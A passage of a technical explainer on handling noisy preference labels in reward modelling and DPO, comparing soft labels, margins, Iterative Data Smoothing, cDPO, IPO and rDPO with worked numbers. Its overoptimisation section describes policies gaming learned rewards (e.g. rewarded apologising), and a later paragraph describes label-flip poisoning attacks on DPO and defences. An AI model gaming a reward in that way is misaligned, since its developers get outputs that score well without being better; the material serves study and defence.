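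Soft labels helped a great deal on the strongest tenth. GPT-4 agreed with nearly all the strongest labels it checked, so there were few mistakes to correct, and the benefit seems to come from limiting the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that hard labels let the model reach a loss near zero by learning surface patterns, and that soft labels prevent this.

### Adaptive margins

Preference strength can also set a required margin between the two rewards. The loss is then

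−log σ(r_w − r_l − s)

where s is the preference strength. The formula printed by Wang and colleagues subtracts s outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give the usual form with the margin inside.

For a strong preference, the margin has the opposite effect from smoothing. At a reward gap of 2, the gradient that increases the gap has a magnitude of 0.12 for an ordinary comparison and 0.73 with s = 3. For a pair with a strength of −5.86, the margin weakens the gradient. If the model's reward gap is also −5.86, the magnitude drops from nearly 1 to 0.5, so the model still learns from the wrong label, but more slowly.

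In Wang and colleagues' tests, the margin alone helped slightly on the strongest tenth and on the ambiguous group. Combining it with soft labels worked particularly well on the strongest tenth, because the margin preserves differences in strength and the soft labels limit overfitting.

A margin can make training unstable if nothing limits its size. Chittepu and colleagues asked which of two preferences was stronger and used the model's reward gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. When they trained with DPO, the growing margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode, so they clipped the margins to a fixed range. They also found that the version with the most accurate rankings did not write the best answers. Higher accuracy on comparisons, such as *GRAM* reports, therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy (the language model that developers train against the reward).

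### Correcting individual labels before training a policy

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the whole dataset. The ordinary model's accuracy on the original validation labels rose for about 4,500 steps and then fell. It peaked higher than the accuracy of the models trained with flipped or softened labels, but this advantage disappeared on validation sets cleaned with GPT-4. Part of the advantage had come from predicting the raters' mistakes.

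Flipping corrects labels without limiting the model's confidence. With the weakest tenth flipped, most of the model's predictions settled near 0 or 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary model. The model became confident sooner because fewer examples contradicted one another.

In a follow-up paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, convert the preference strength s of each pair directly into a soft label:

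target for the given order = σ(s)

The targets for the three examples above are about 0.003, 0.501 and 0.9999. The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals s, so the method amounts to distillation from the average of the ten models. The optimal gap is finite, as with uniform smoothing, but it differs from pair to pair and can favor the response the rater rejected.

The team trained policies on the resulting reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 then compared 100 answers per test with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The table gives wins and losses, with the rest ties, and the score on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions on which the ordinary policy scored 5.82:

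| Reward model | Harmlessness, wins–losses | Helpfulness, wins–losses | Summaries, wins–losses | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 6.11 |
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 6.22 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 6.27 |
| Soft labels from strength | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 6.32 |

Flipping alone achieved nearly all the gain in harmlessness, and the difference between 66 and 69 wins means little with only 100 prompts. Most of that gain must have come from reversing particular labels, which a fixed smoothing rate can't do. On summaries, where Wang and colleagues describe the labels as less noisy, the methods that used the strength of each preference did better than flipping. On Arena-Hard, another set of difficult questions, the policy trained with soft labels averaged 386 tokens per answer, against 338 for the ordinary policy,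 and length can influence a language model acting as a judge.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

The methods above need ten reward models. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses only one, which softens its own labels as it trains. The method is meant for answers that appear in very few comparisons.

Suppose three possible answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The first answer wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, so the estimated gap is close to the true value of 1. But for the pair compared only once, training keeps raising the winner's estimated reward relative to the loser's, without limit. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, a policy trained to maximise the estimated reward will always choose it.

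Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's algorithm starts with hard labels, y = 1 if the rater preferred the first answer of a pair and y = 0 otherwise. It then repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels for one pass through the data.
2. Move each label towards the model's prediction, y ← (1 − η)y + ησ(r_1 − r_2), where r_1 and r_2 are the new rewards and η is a fixed rate.

The method can soften some labels and reverse others. Suppose a pair starts with y = 1 and η = 0.7, the value in their language experiments. If, after the first pass, the model gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning, the label becomes 0.965. At 60% it becomes 0.72, and at 20% it becomes 0.44, which favours the other answer.

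In theory, the method works because rewards and labels change at different speeds. An answer that appears in many comparisons gets many updates, so its reward approaches the right value before its labels have softened much. For a rare answer, the labels move towards one half before the reward has changed much, so the reward stays close to where it started. The effect resembles pessimism, the reinforcement learning principle of discounting options with little evidence for them.

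Uniform smoothing handles the same example less well. At ε = 0.1, the gap between the first two answers shrinks from 1 to 0.78. If the third answer wins its only comparison, smoothing puts its reward 2.20 above the first answer's. The error is now finite, but the wrong answer still has the highest reward. This happens because smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether a pair was compared once or a thousand times.

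Iterative Data Smoothing depends on stopping at the right time. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that the rewards and labels both stop changing only when all rewards are equal and all labels are one half, so training for long enough would erase what the model had learned. In practice, they returned to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each pass. A second version of the algorithm has a fixed point with the correct rewards, but it did worse in early experiments and still overfitted.

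The first test of Iterative Data Smoothing used simulated choices with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. In a single random run, ordinary training and an existing pessimistic method both overfitted, while the test loss of Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling.

The language experiments treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to relabel the HH comparisons at random according to the Bradley-Terry model. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were then trained on the new labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but the loss of Iterative Data Smoothing continued to fall. For each method, the reward model with the lowest validation loss was used to train a policy with PPO. The true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with Iterative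 Data Smoothing. On a set of summaries, the reward models differed less in accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly.

The comparison is fair to ordinary training, which also used early stopping. But the simulated labels contained only random variation, while real raters can make the same mistake repeatedly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge that such bias may also contribute to the problem.

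### Smoothing and overoptimisation

The fall in true reward in that experiment is an example of overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its learned reward after its answers have stopped improving. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human judges found that a policy trained with PPO had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, although its learned reward rose throughout.

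Researchers often study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao did. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the set-up, in which researchers train a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, train a policy against the smaller model, and score the result with the gold model to avoid the cost of human judges.

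Smoothing keeps the rewards of compared answers closer together. If it only scales all the rewards down by the same factor, it does little to reduce overoptimisation, because a developer could get the same policy by strengthening the KL penalty. The best policy depends on the rewards only through exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a constant standard deviation before reinforcement learning, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage.

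To do more than the penalty, smoothing must change some rewards relative to others. It does this for the three answers above when the third wins its only comparison. Suppose the starting model chooses all three equally often and β = 1. With ordinary training taken to its limit, the policy always chooses the third answer, whose true reward is 0. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 keeps the reward gap finite, so the policy chooses that answer 86% of the time and the best one 10% of the time. This raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.10, which is still below the starting model's 0.33.

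*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to avoid very large gaps between similar answers. Suppose the true rewards of nearby answers differ by at most d, but the reward model gives a share p of such pairs a gap larger than K, with K above d. Its expected Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

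2p(σ(K) − σ(d))²

Large gaps between similar answers therefore indicate a poorer fit. Smoothing should make these gaps rarer, but the paper instead proposes a penalty on gradients.

The experimental evidence on smoothing is indirect. When Wang and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, those using the ordinary reward model or the margin alone drifted rapidly and erratically from the starting model late in training, while those using reward models with flipped or softened labels drifted steadily. But the soft labels applied only to pairs with negative strength and were combined with a margin, and steady drift does not show that the answers were good. *RRPO* (2025) combined label smoothing with two other forms of regularisation in a reward model that recognises emotion in synthetic speech, to guard against policies that exploit the model's errors. Neither study isolates the effect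 of a fixed smoothing rate on overoptimisation, though Chowdhury and colleagues compared smoothed and noise-corrected reward models under PPO in their work on robust DPO.

The best-known defences limit how far the policy may move, use ensembles of reward models, or average several models' weights, rather than soften labels (*PIRA*, 2025). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also recommends ensembles for estimating uncertainty. Disagreement between the models can be a sign that an answer is unfamiliar and its reward unreliable, whereas uniform smoothing uses the same target for every pair. Clean labels help but are probably not enough. In the 2025 study with human judges, adding 15% label noise to the reward model's training data lowered the gold reward under every algorithm, and the best results came from a method that keeps the policy close to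 behaviour the reward model has seen.

Errors can also be systematic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case study in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If the preferred answers contain more apologies than the rejected ones, smoothing reduces the reward for apologising but leaves it positive, so a policy can still increase its reward by apologising more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can fit the preference data well and still be a poor target for optimisation, and lists designing objectives that tolerate such errors as an open problem.

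Christiano and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2017 when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The random-answer assumption did not prevent this, because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. They solved the problem by continuing to ask people to compare new clips as the agent's behaviour changed.

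## A fixed flip rate in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so changing its loss directly changes how far the language model moves from its reference. Its margin is m = βh, where h is how much the log-odds of writing the preferred answer instead of the rejected one have risen since training began. The model starts identical to its reference, so h starts at zero for every pair. On a pair with one hard label, ordinary DPO raises h without limit.

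Conservative DPO (cDPO) limits h by smoothing the label, and IPO does so by giving it a fixed target. Robust DPO (rDPO) makes the same assumption about flipped labels as cDPO but changes the loss in the opposite direction.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO in a short note in 2023. With ε as the assumed probability that a label is flipped, the loss gives weight 1 − ε to the order in the data and ε to the reverse:

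L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is the same loss as for a smoothed reward model, so the best margin is again ln((1 − ε)/ε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, training on a single label stops increasing the margin at m = 2.20, or h = 22 nats.

Chowdhury and colleagues also derive this loss from a model of the noise. If labels flip with probability ε, the model's probability for the label in the data is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact likelihood loss is

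L_lik = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

This is forward correction, which Christiano and colleagues used for their reward models. The logarithm is a concave function, so the log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). It follows that L_lik is never larger than L_cDPO. These are the two losses at ε = 0.1:

| Margin m | Likelihood loss with flips | cDPO loss |
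|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.25 | 4.51 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The cDPO loss is an upper bound on the likelihood loss, and the two are equal only at a margin of zero. Above a margin of 2.20, the cDPO loss rises while the likelihood loss keeps falling. The limit on confidence therefore comes from replacing the likelihood loss with this bound, not from the noise model.

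A value of 22 nats means that the model's odds of writing the preferred answer instead of the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can produce this increase, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, the model can reach 22 nats by raising the log-probability of each preferred token by 0.055 on average and lowering that of each rejected token by the same amount.

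The cDPO loss fixes only h, although *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes it as training to a fixed distance from the reference model. If the log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 10 nats and that of the rejected answer by 32, h would still be 22. *C2-DPO* (2025) discusses this fall in both probabilities under DPO, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making the rejected answer less likely. Label smoothing does not prevent these falls in probability.

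### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues limit the margin without assuming that any labels are wrong. They start from a general objective for a policy π:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the model that supplied the comparisons, and τ plays the role of β. The function Ψ sets how much a higher chance of winning is worth. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as DPO's. Log-odds give large rewards for small gains near certainty. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, and raising it to 100% adds an infinite amount, which no finite penalty can outweigh.

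Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, sets Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1. The best policy then has a finite h for every pair:

h(y, y′) = (P(y) − P(y′)) / τ

where P(y) is the average chance that y beats an answer from the comparison model. To estimate this from single labels, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use each comparison in both orders. The target for h is 1/τ with the winner first and 0 with the loser first. Averaging the two squared errors gives

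½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant

so the IPO loss is simply the squared distance between h and 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, training stops at h = 5, where the odds have grown by a factor of about 148. This is a much tighter limit than cDPO's. On the margin scale, IPO's target is always 0.5, which corresponds to a preference of 62%, and cDPO would stop there only with a flip rate of 0.38.

When the reference model writes two answers equally often and every rater prefers the first, DPO moves all the probability to the first answer, whatever the value of τ. IPO gives it 99.3% at τ = 0.1 and 62% at τ = 1, so a larger penalty still keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

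The paper's experiments are small illustrations with three or four possible answers. In one, an answer never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero at every penalty strength. With IPO, the probability stayed near its reference value when the penalty was strong. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that such answers are common in real data, since many answers appear only once in a small dataset. They left tests on language models to later work.

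### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the cDPO loss is biased. If one averages it over random flips of a label, the result differs from the DPO loss on the clean label. To remove the bias, they look for a preference score whose log-odds are the same with and without noise, and choose

s(m) = σ(m)^(1−ε) / σ(−m)^ε

Exchanging the two answers changes m to −m. The ratio s(m)/s(−m) simplifies to σ(m)/σ(−m), as in ordinary DPO. The rDPO loss is the negative logarithm of this score, divided by 1 − 2ε:

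L_rDPO = [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is the two-class backward correction applied to DPO, so its average over random flips equals the clean DPO loss. At ε = 0.1, it weights the given order by 1.125 and the reversed order by −0.125.

Chowdhury and colleagues also object that the likelihood loss with flips is biased. It is biased in their sense, but its optimum is still the clean preference, so the bias does less harm here than the objection suggests. They did not include this loss in their experiments.

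### One pair with one label

The losses differ most on pairs that the model already ranks with confidence. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes its margin upwards, with ε = 0.1:

| Loss | Push at m = −5 | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 5 | Where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | never |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 | m = 2.20 |
| rDPO | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 | never |
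| Likelihood with flips | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.006 | never |

At m = −5, the label has almost no effect under the likelihood loss, as under the random-answer assumption in a reward model. cDPO reduces DPO's push only from 0.99 to 0.89, and rDPO increases it. IPO's push is proportional to the distance from its target, so it is eleven times as strong at m = −5 as at zero, whereas DPO's is twice as strong.

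DPO pushes on each pair with strength σ(−m). cDPO subtracts ε from this, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 when ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO therefore pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but argue that it also pushes harder in the right direction on correctly labelled pairs, which are more numerous. The correction works only on average and does not identify which labels are wrong.

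Because of the same constant, the gradient of rDPO's loss with respect to m never falls below 0.125 in magnitude, whereas DPO's is almost zero at m = 5. If a network can memorise each label separately, rDPO makes it overconfident faster than DPO does.

### One pair with many labels

The picture changes when many people label the same pair, or when a network treats many similar pairs alike. Suppose that 80% of people truly prefer the first answer and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The first answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. Each loss now has a finite optimum:

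| Loss | Preference learned | Margin m | h at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| cDPO | 69% | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| rDPO | 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| Likelihood with flips | 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 |

The noise has already moved the recorded preference from 80% towards 50%, and cDPO moves it further towards 50% instead of correcting for the noise. rDPO and the likelihood loss recover the true preference.

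All four losses rank the answers correctly, but they differ in how strongly the resulting policy favours the better one. Small differences in the learned preference have a large effect on the policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by about a million with rDPO, 35,000 with DPO and 3,300 with cDPO.

Lowering β can offset the shrinkage in cDPO, but no single value corrects every pair. For this pair, β = 0.058 would restore h to 13.9, but the right value for a pair with a true preference of 95% would be 0.045.

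Flips affect IPO differently, scaling its optimum by the same factor whatever the pair's true preference. If a share q of the labels favours the first of two answers, the IPO loss on that pair is lowest at h = (2q − 1)/(2τ). Flips at rate ε multiply 2q − 1, and therefore this optimum, by 1 − 2ε. At τ = 0.1, the optimum in the example falls from 3.0 to 2.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest applying their correction to IPO too. Expanding the corrected loss gives ordinary IPO with the target divided by 1 − 2ε, so at ε = 0.1 a target of 5 becomes 6.25. Label smoothing multiplies the target by 1 − 2ε. Both are equivalent to changing τ, so with a squared loss, knowing a uniform flip rate gives a developer nothing that tuning τ would not. Unlike rDPO, the corrected IPO loss also keeps a finite optimum on a single label.

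### Choosing the wrong flip rate

These optima assume that ε matches the noise. The next table keeps the same labels, 74% of which favour the first answer, and varies only the ε that the developer chooses:

| Chosen ε | Preference learned by cDPO | Preference learned by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 72% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 60% | no finite optimum |

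At ε = 0.3, rDPO would need a preference of 110% to explain the labels, so its margin grows without limit even though a quarter of the labels disagree. With cDPO, an excessive ε only makes the model more cautious. That caution is a practical reason to use cDPO when the flip rate is unknown, but it does not show that cDPO corrects label noise.

A good value for ε is hard to find. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, counting ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. An ambiguous pair has no wrong label to correct, so setting ε to such a figure would overcorrect. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and recommend choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

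A single flip rate can also be correct on average but wrong for nearly every pair, as with clear and blurred pictures. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticises both cDPO and rDPO for applying the same correction to all pairs.

### What the error bound says

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove how quickly rDPO approaches the best parameters as data accumulate. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, the estimation error is at most of the order

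1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The constant γ is a lower limit on the slope of the sigmoid over the margins the model can reach. At a margin of 5 that slope is 0.0066, which alone multiplies the bound by about 150.

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) reflects the information lost to flips. Take 100 labels of a pair on which everyone agrees. With no noise, all 100 favour the better answer. At ε = 0.4, about 60 favour it and 40 favour the other, so its lead has shrunk from 100 to 20. rDPO multiplies the lead by five to restore it, and the random variation in the lead grows by the same factor. Since the error falls only with the square root of n, keeping the same accuracy takes 25 times as much data:

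| Flip rate ε | Factor on the error, 1/(1 − 2ε) | Factor on the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance of the loss stays bounded, but they first drop the division by 1 − 2ε, a change that doesn't affect the optimum. With the division restored, flips give the loss on one pair a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) · |m| / (1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.4 and m = 2 this is 4.9, while the clean loss that rDPO estimates is 0.13.

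The proof also requires the starting model's answers to cover the feature space well, so that the error in the parameters can be converted into a bound on lost reward. For neural networks in general, part of the error bound does not vanish as the data grow. The paper gives no corresponding bound for cDPO or for DPO trained on noisy labels, so the theorem shows that rDPO can learn from flipped labels but not how much better it is than these alternatives.

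### The original experiments

The main test used film reviews from the website IMDb. Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-2 large, a small language model, the first 20 tokens of a review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For each opening, the model wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs, and the team kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 such pairs after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. These are the average rewards, where 1 is the most positive:

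| Method | After 200 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which gives no incentive to widen the margin m beyond 1. The spread of the rewards suggests that most reviews scored close to 0 or 1, so the average reward is roughly the share of positive reviews. About one review in six was still negative after cDPO, compared with one in a hundred after rDPO.

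rDPO did as well as DPO on clean labels, which is a striking result with 40% noise. But the order of the methods has a simpler explanation too. The classifier decided every comparison, so the clean preferences are certain and 60% of the noisy labels point the right way. If all the methods used β = 0.1 and cDPO used the true flip rate, the best values of h for a group of similar pairs would be 0.8 for cDPO, 1 for IPO, 4 for DPO and 10 for SLiC, with no limit for rDPO. The rewards follow almost the same order.

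In this task, a policy scores higher if it moves further towards positive reviews, and the score includes no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Plain DPO with a smaller β might therefore have narrowed the gap. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference model would separate the benefit of noise correction from the benefit of moving further.

The short training run also favoured rDPO. A thousand steps of 16 pairs is only 1.6 passes over the data, which leaves little time for the model to memorise individual labels or for the unbounded loss to cause problems.

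In a second test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the same noisy pairs and then trained the policy with PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a smoothed one and 0.94 with a noise-corrected one, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. They say the pattern was similar to that for DPO, but smoothing clearly helped here, whereas cDPO did worse than DPO. This may be because smoothing in DPO directly limits how far the policy moves. With PPO, the policy can still optimise a reward whose differences are small, and it may benefit if the smoothed reward model has memorised fewer wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test this explanation.

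The third test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons without adding any flips. The true noise rate was unknown, so the team tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found 0.1 best and used the same value for cDPO. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the dataset, and report the improvement over the fine-tuned starting model:

| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7b |
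|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Llama-2-13b-chat judged the GPT-2 answers, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7b. The methods rank in the same order for GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b, and the labels contain real human noise. However, only rDPO had its ε tuned, and cDPO might have done better with a smaller ε. Both of the trained models are small by current standards.

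### Later comparisons

Other groups have since used cDPO and rDPO as baselines, with mixed results. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) flipped up to 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data and in UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers graded by GPT-4. The figures are win rates averaged over ten runs, and ROPO is another method designed for noisy preferences:

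| Method | Anthropic, no flips | Anthropic, 20% | Anthropic, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 58.4% |

Here rDPO was never clearly better than plain DPO. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, DPO lost only about five points, as one might expect if random flips weaken preferences without changing their order. ROPO did better even without added flips, so part of its advantage may come from something other than resistance to artificial noise.

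The paper's own methods use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant C. Averaging such a loss over flips gives (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εC. This has its minimum at the same point as the clean loss for any flip rate ε below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is one such loss and reached 82.1% on the Anthropic data with 40% flips.

The sigmoid loss is also bounded, and the size of its gradient at m = −5 is only 0.007, so a label that the model finds very improbable hardly affects training. However, the optimal margin does not reflect the strength of a preference, because it is infinite whether 55% or 95% of labels favour an answer.

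*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a clearer advantage for rDPO over cDPO. This study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, on UltraFeedback with known flip rates, and compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% means that the noise did no harm:

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
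| cDPO, true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |

rDPO's lead over cDPO grew from 5.5 points with 10% of the labels flipped to 10.1 points with 30% flipped. In another set of runs in the same study, the two methods were nearly level, with rDPO averaging 30.4% and cDPO 29.3%. The advantage therefore depends on the training setup. A developer with real data also would not know the true flip rate.

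In the results from Chowdhury and colleagues and from *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, cDPO matched plain DPO at best and often did worse, which agrees with the example of the many labels.

Flips can also be deliberate. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses chosen labels to steer the model towards a particular policy. For log-linear policies, reversing a label changes the DPO gradient by an amount that does not depend on the current parameters, because the gradient weights for the original and reversed labels, σ(−m) and σ(m), always add up to 1. The defender can therefore work out in advance which pairs would do the most damage if flipped. One of the paper's two defences removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, and the other gives them less weight.

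rDPO offers no protection against such an attack, because its guarantee assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. Under rDPO, the change in the gradient from one flip is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.25 at ε = 0.1. Under cDPO it is smaller, at 0.8 times the DPO value, but the influence of honest labels shrinks by the same factor.

### Names and library settings

Papers use the name rDPO for different losses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) attributes rDPO to Chowdhury and colleagues but prints the formula with a plus sign before the term for the reversed order, which makes it cDPO. *DARC* (2026) uses the name for a loss that assumes the worst label probability within a permitted range. If the range is 80% to 100%, the worst case for a positive margin is always 80%, so training on a pair stops at m = 1.39. This limits confidence, as cDPO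 does. When comparing results, checking the sign of the reversed term is safer than relying on the name.

An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described cDPO as the default loss with a value set for label_smoothing. The current page no longer lists cDPO and describes label_smoothing only for robust DPO and for EXO, a different loss. For robust DPO, the user selects the loss type "robust" and sets label_smoothing to the flip probability, which must be below 0.5. The manual gives 0.1 as a typical value, but the default is zero.

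IPO has its own loss type in TRL, with the beta setting serving as τ. According to the older documentation, TRL averaged log-likelihoods over the tokens of an answer for IPO, whereas it sums them for DPO. A value of τ taken from the theory does not carry over to an implementation that averages. With τ = 0.1, the target of 5 then applies to each token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that corresponds to 1,000 nats on the summed scale, which is too large to be much of a limit.

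Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a learning rate of 0.01 in its settings for reproducing the IPO paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They used that rate for toy problems with a handful of answers, and it is 10,000 times TRL's default for language models.

Other libraries offer similar controls. LLaMA-Factory has a smoothing setting and an IPO loss but no robust option, while EasyDeL has all three. Google's Gemma library includes label smoothing in its DPO loss. Smoothing defaults to zero in all three libraries, so developers train on hard labels unless they change it. EasyDeL's manual says that smoothing helps to prevent overconfidence, while PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, the manual page for the torchtune library, says that it encodes uncertainty about the labels. EasyDeL's description is more accurate for the cDPO loss.

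## Preference labels graded pair by pair

Graded labels replace the fixed flip rate ε with a soft preference label q for each pair, where q is the probability that the first answer beats the second. The simplest way to train on them is to replace 1 − ε and ε in the cDPO loss with q and 1 − q. The loss for a pair is then lowest when its margin is ln(q/(1 − q)).

Preference strength estimated by an ensemble of reward models also varies between pairs, but those models were trained on the labels they grade. Grades from outside the training process can be the votes of several raters, an AI judge's probabilities, or quality scores for the two answers.

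### What the grades measure

The share of raters who chose an answer is the most direct estimate of a preference probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses this share as the label for pairs from several public datasets and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. With few raters, the share can easily reach 100% by chance. Adding one imaginary vote to each side, a form of additive smoothing, would turn three unanimous votes into a label of 80% and thirty into a label of 97%.

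Counting votes also discards their strength, because "clearly better" and "slightly better" count the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether stronger judgements from some raters predict more agreement from another rater whose judgement is withheld. The results support using strength, but they don't show that the points on the rating scale are evenly spaced or how to convert ratings into probabilities.

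An AI judge can grade a pair without further human work. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) show a judge the prompt and both answers. They take the probabilities it gives to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" and rescale them so they add up to 1. This measures the judge's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would agree. On the original pairs of popular preference datasets, most of these labels were between 0.95 and 1, although human raters often disagree on similar data.

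Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so Furuta and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50%. The label then looks as if the judge found the answers about equally good, but it contains no information about them.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists two other ways to get a grade from a judge, asking it for a number or repeating the question and averaging its choices. Repetition measures only how consistent the judge is, so a judge that always favours longer answers will produce a confident but wrong label when the shorter answer is better.

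Quality scores need a conversion into probabilities. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, pass the difference between the two scores through the Bradley-Terry model:

q = σ(γ · (score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer))

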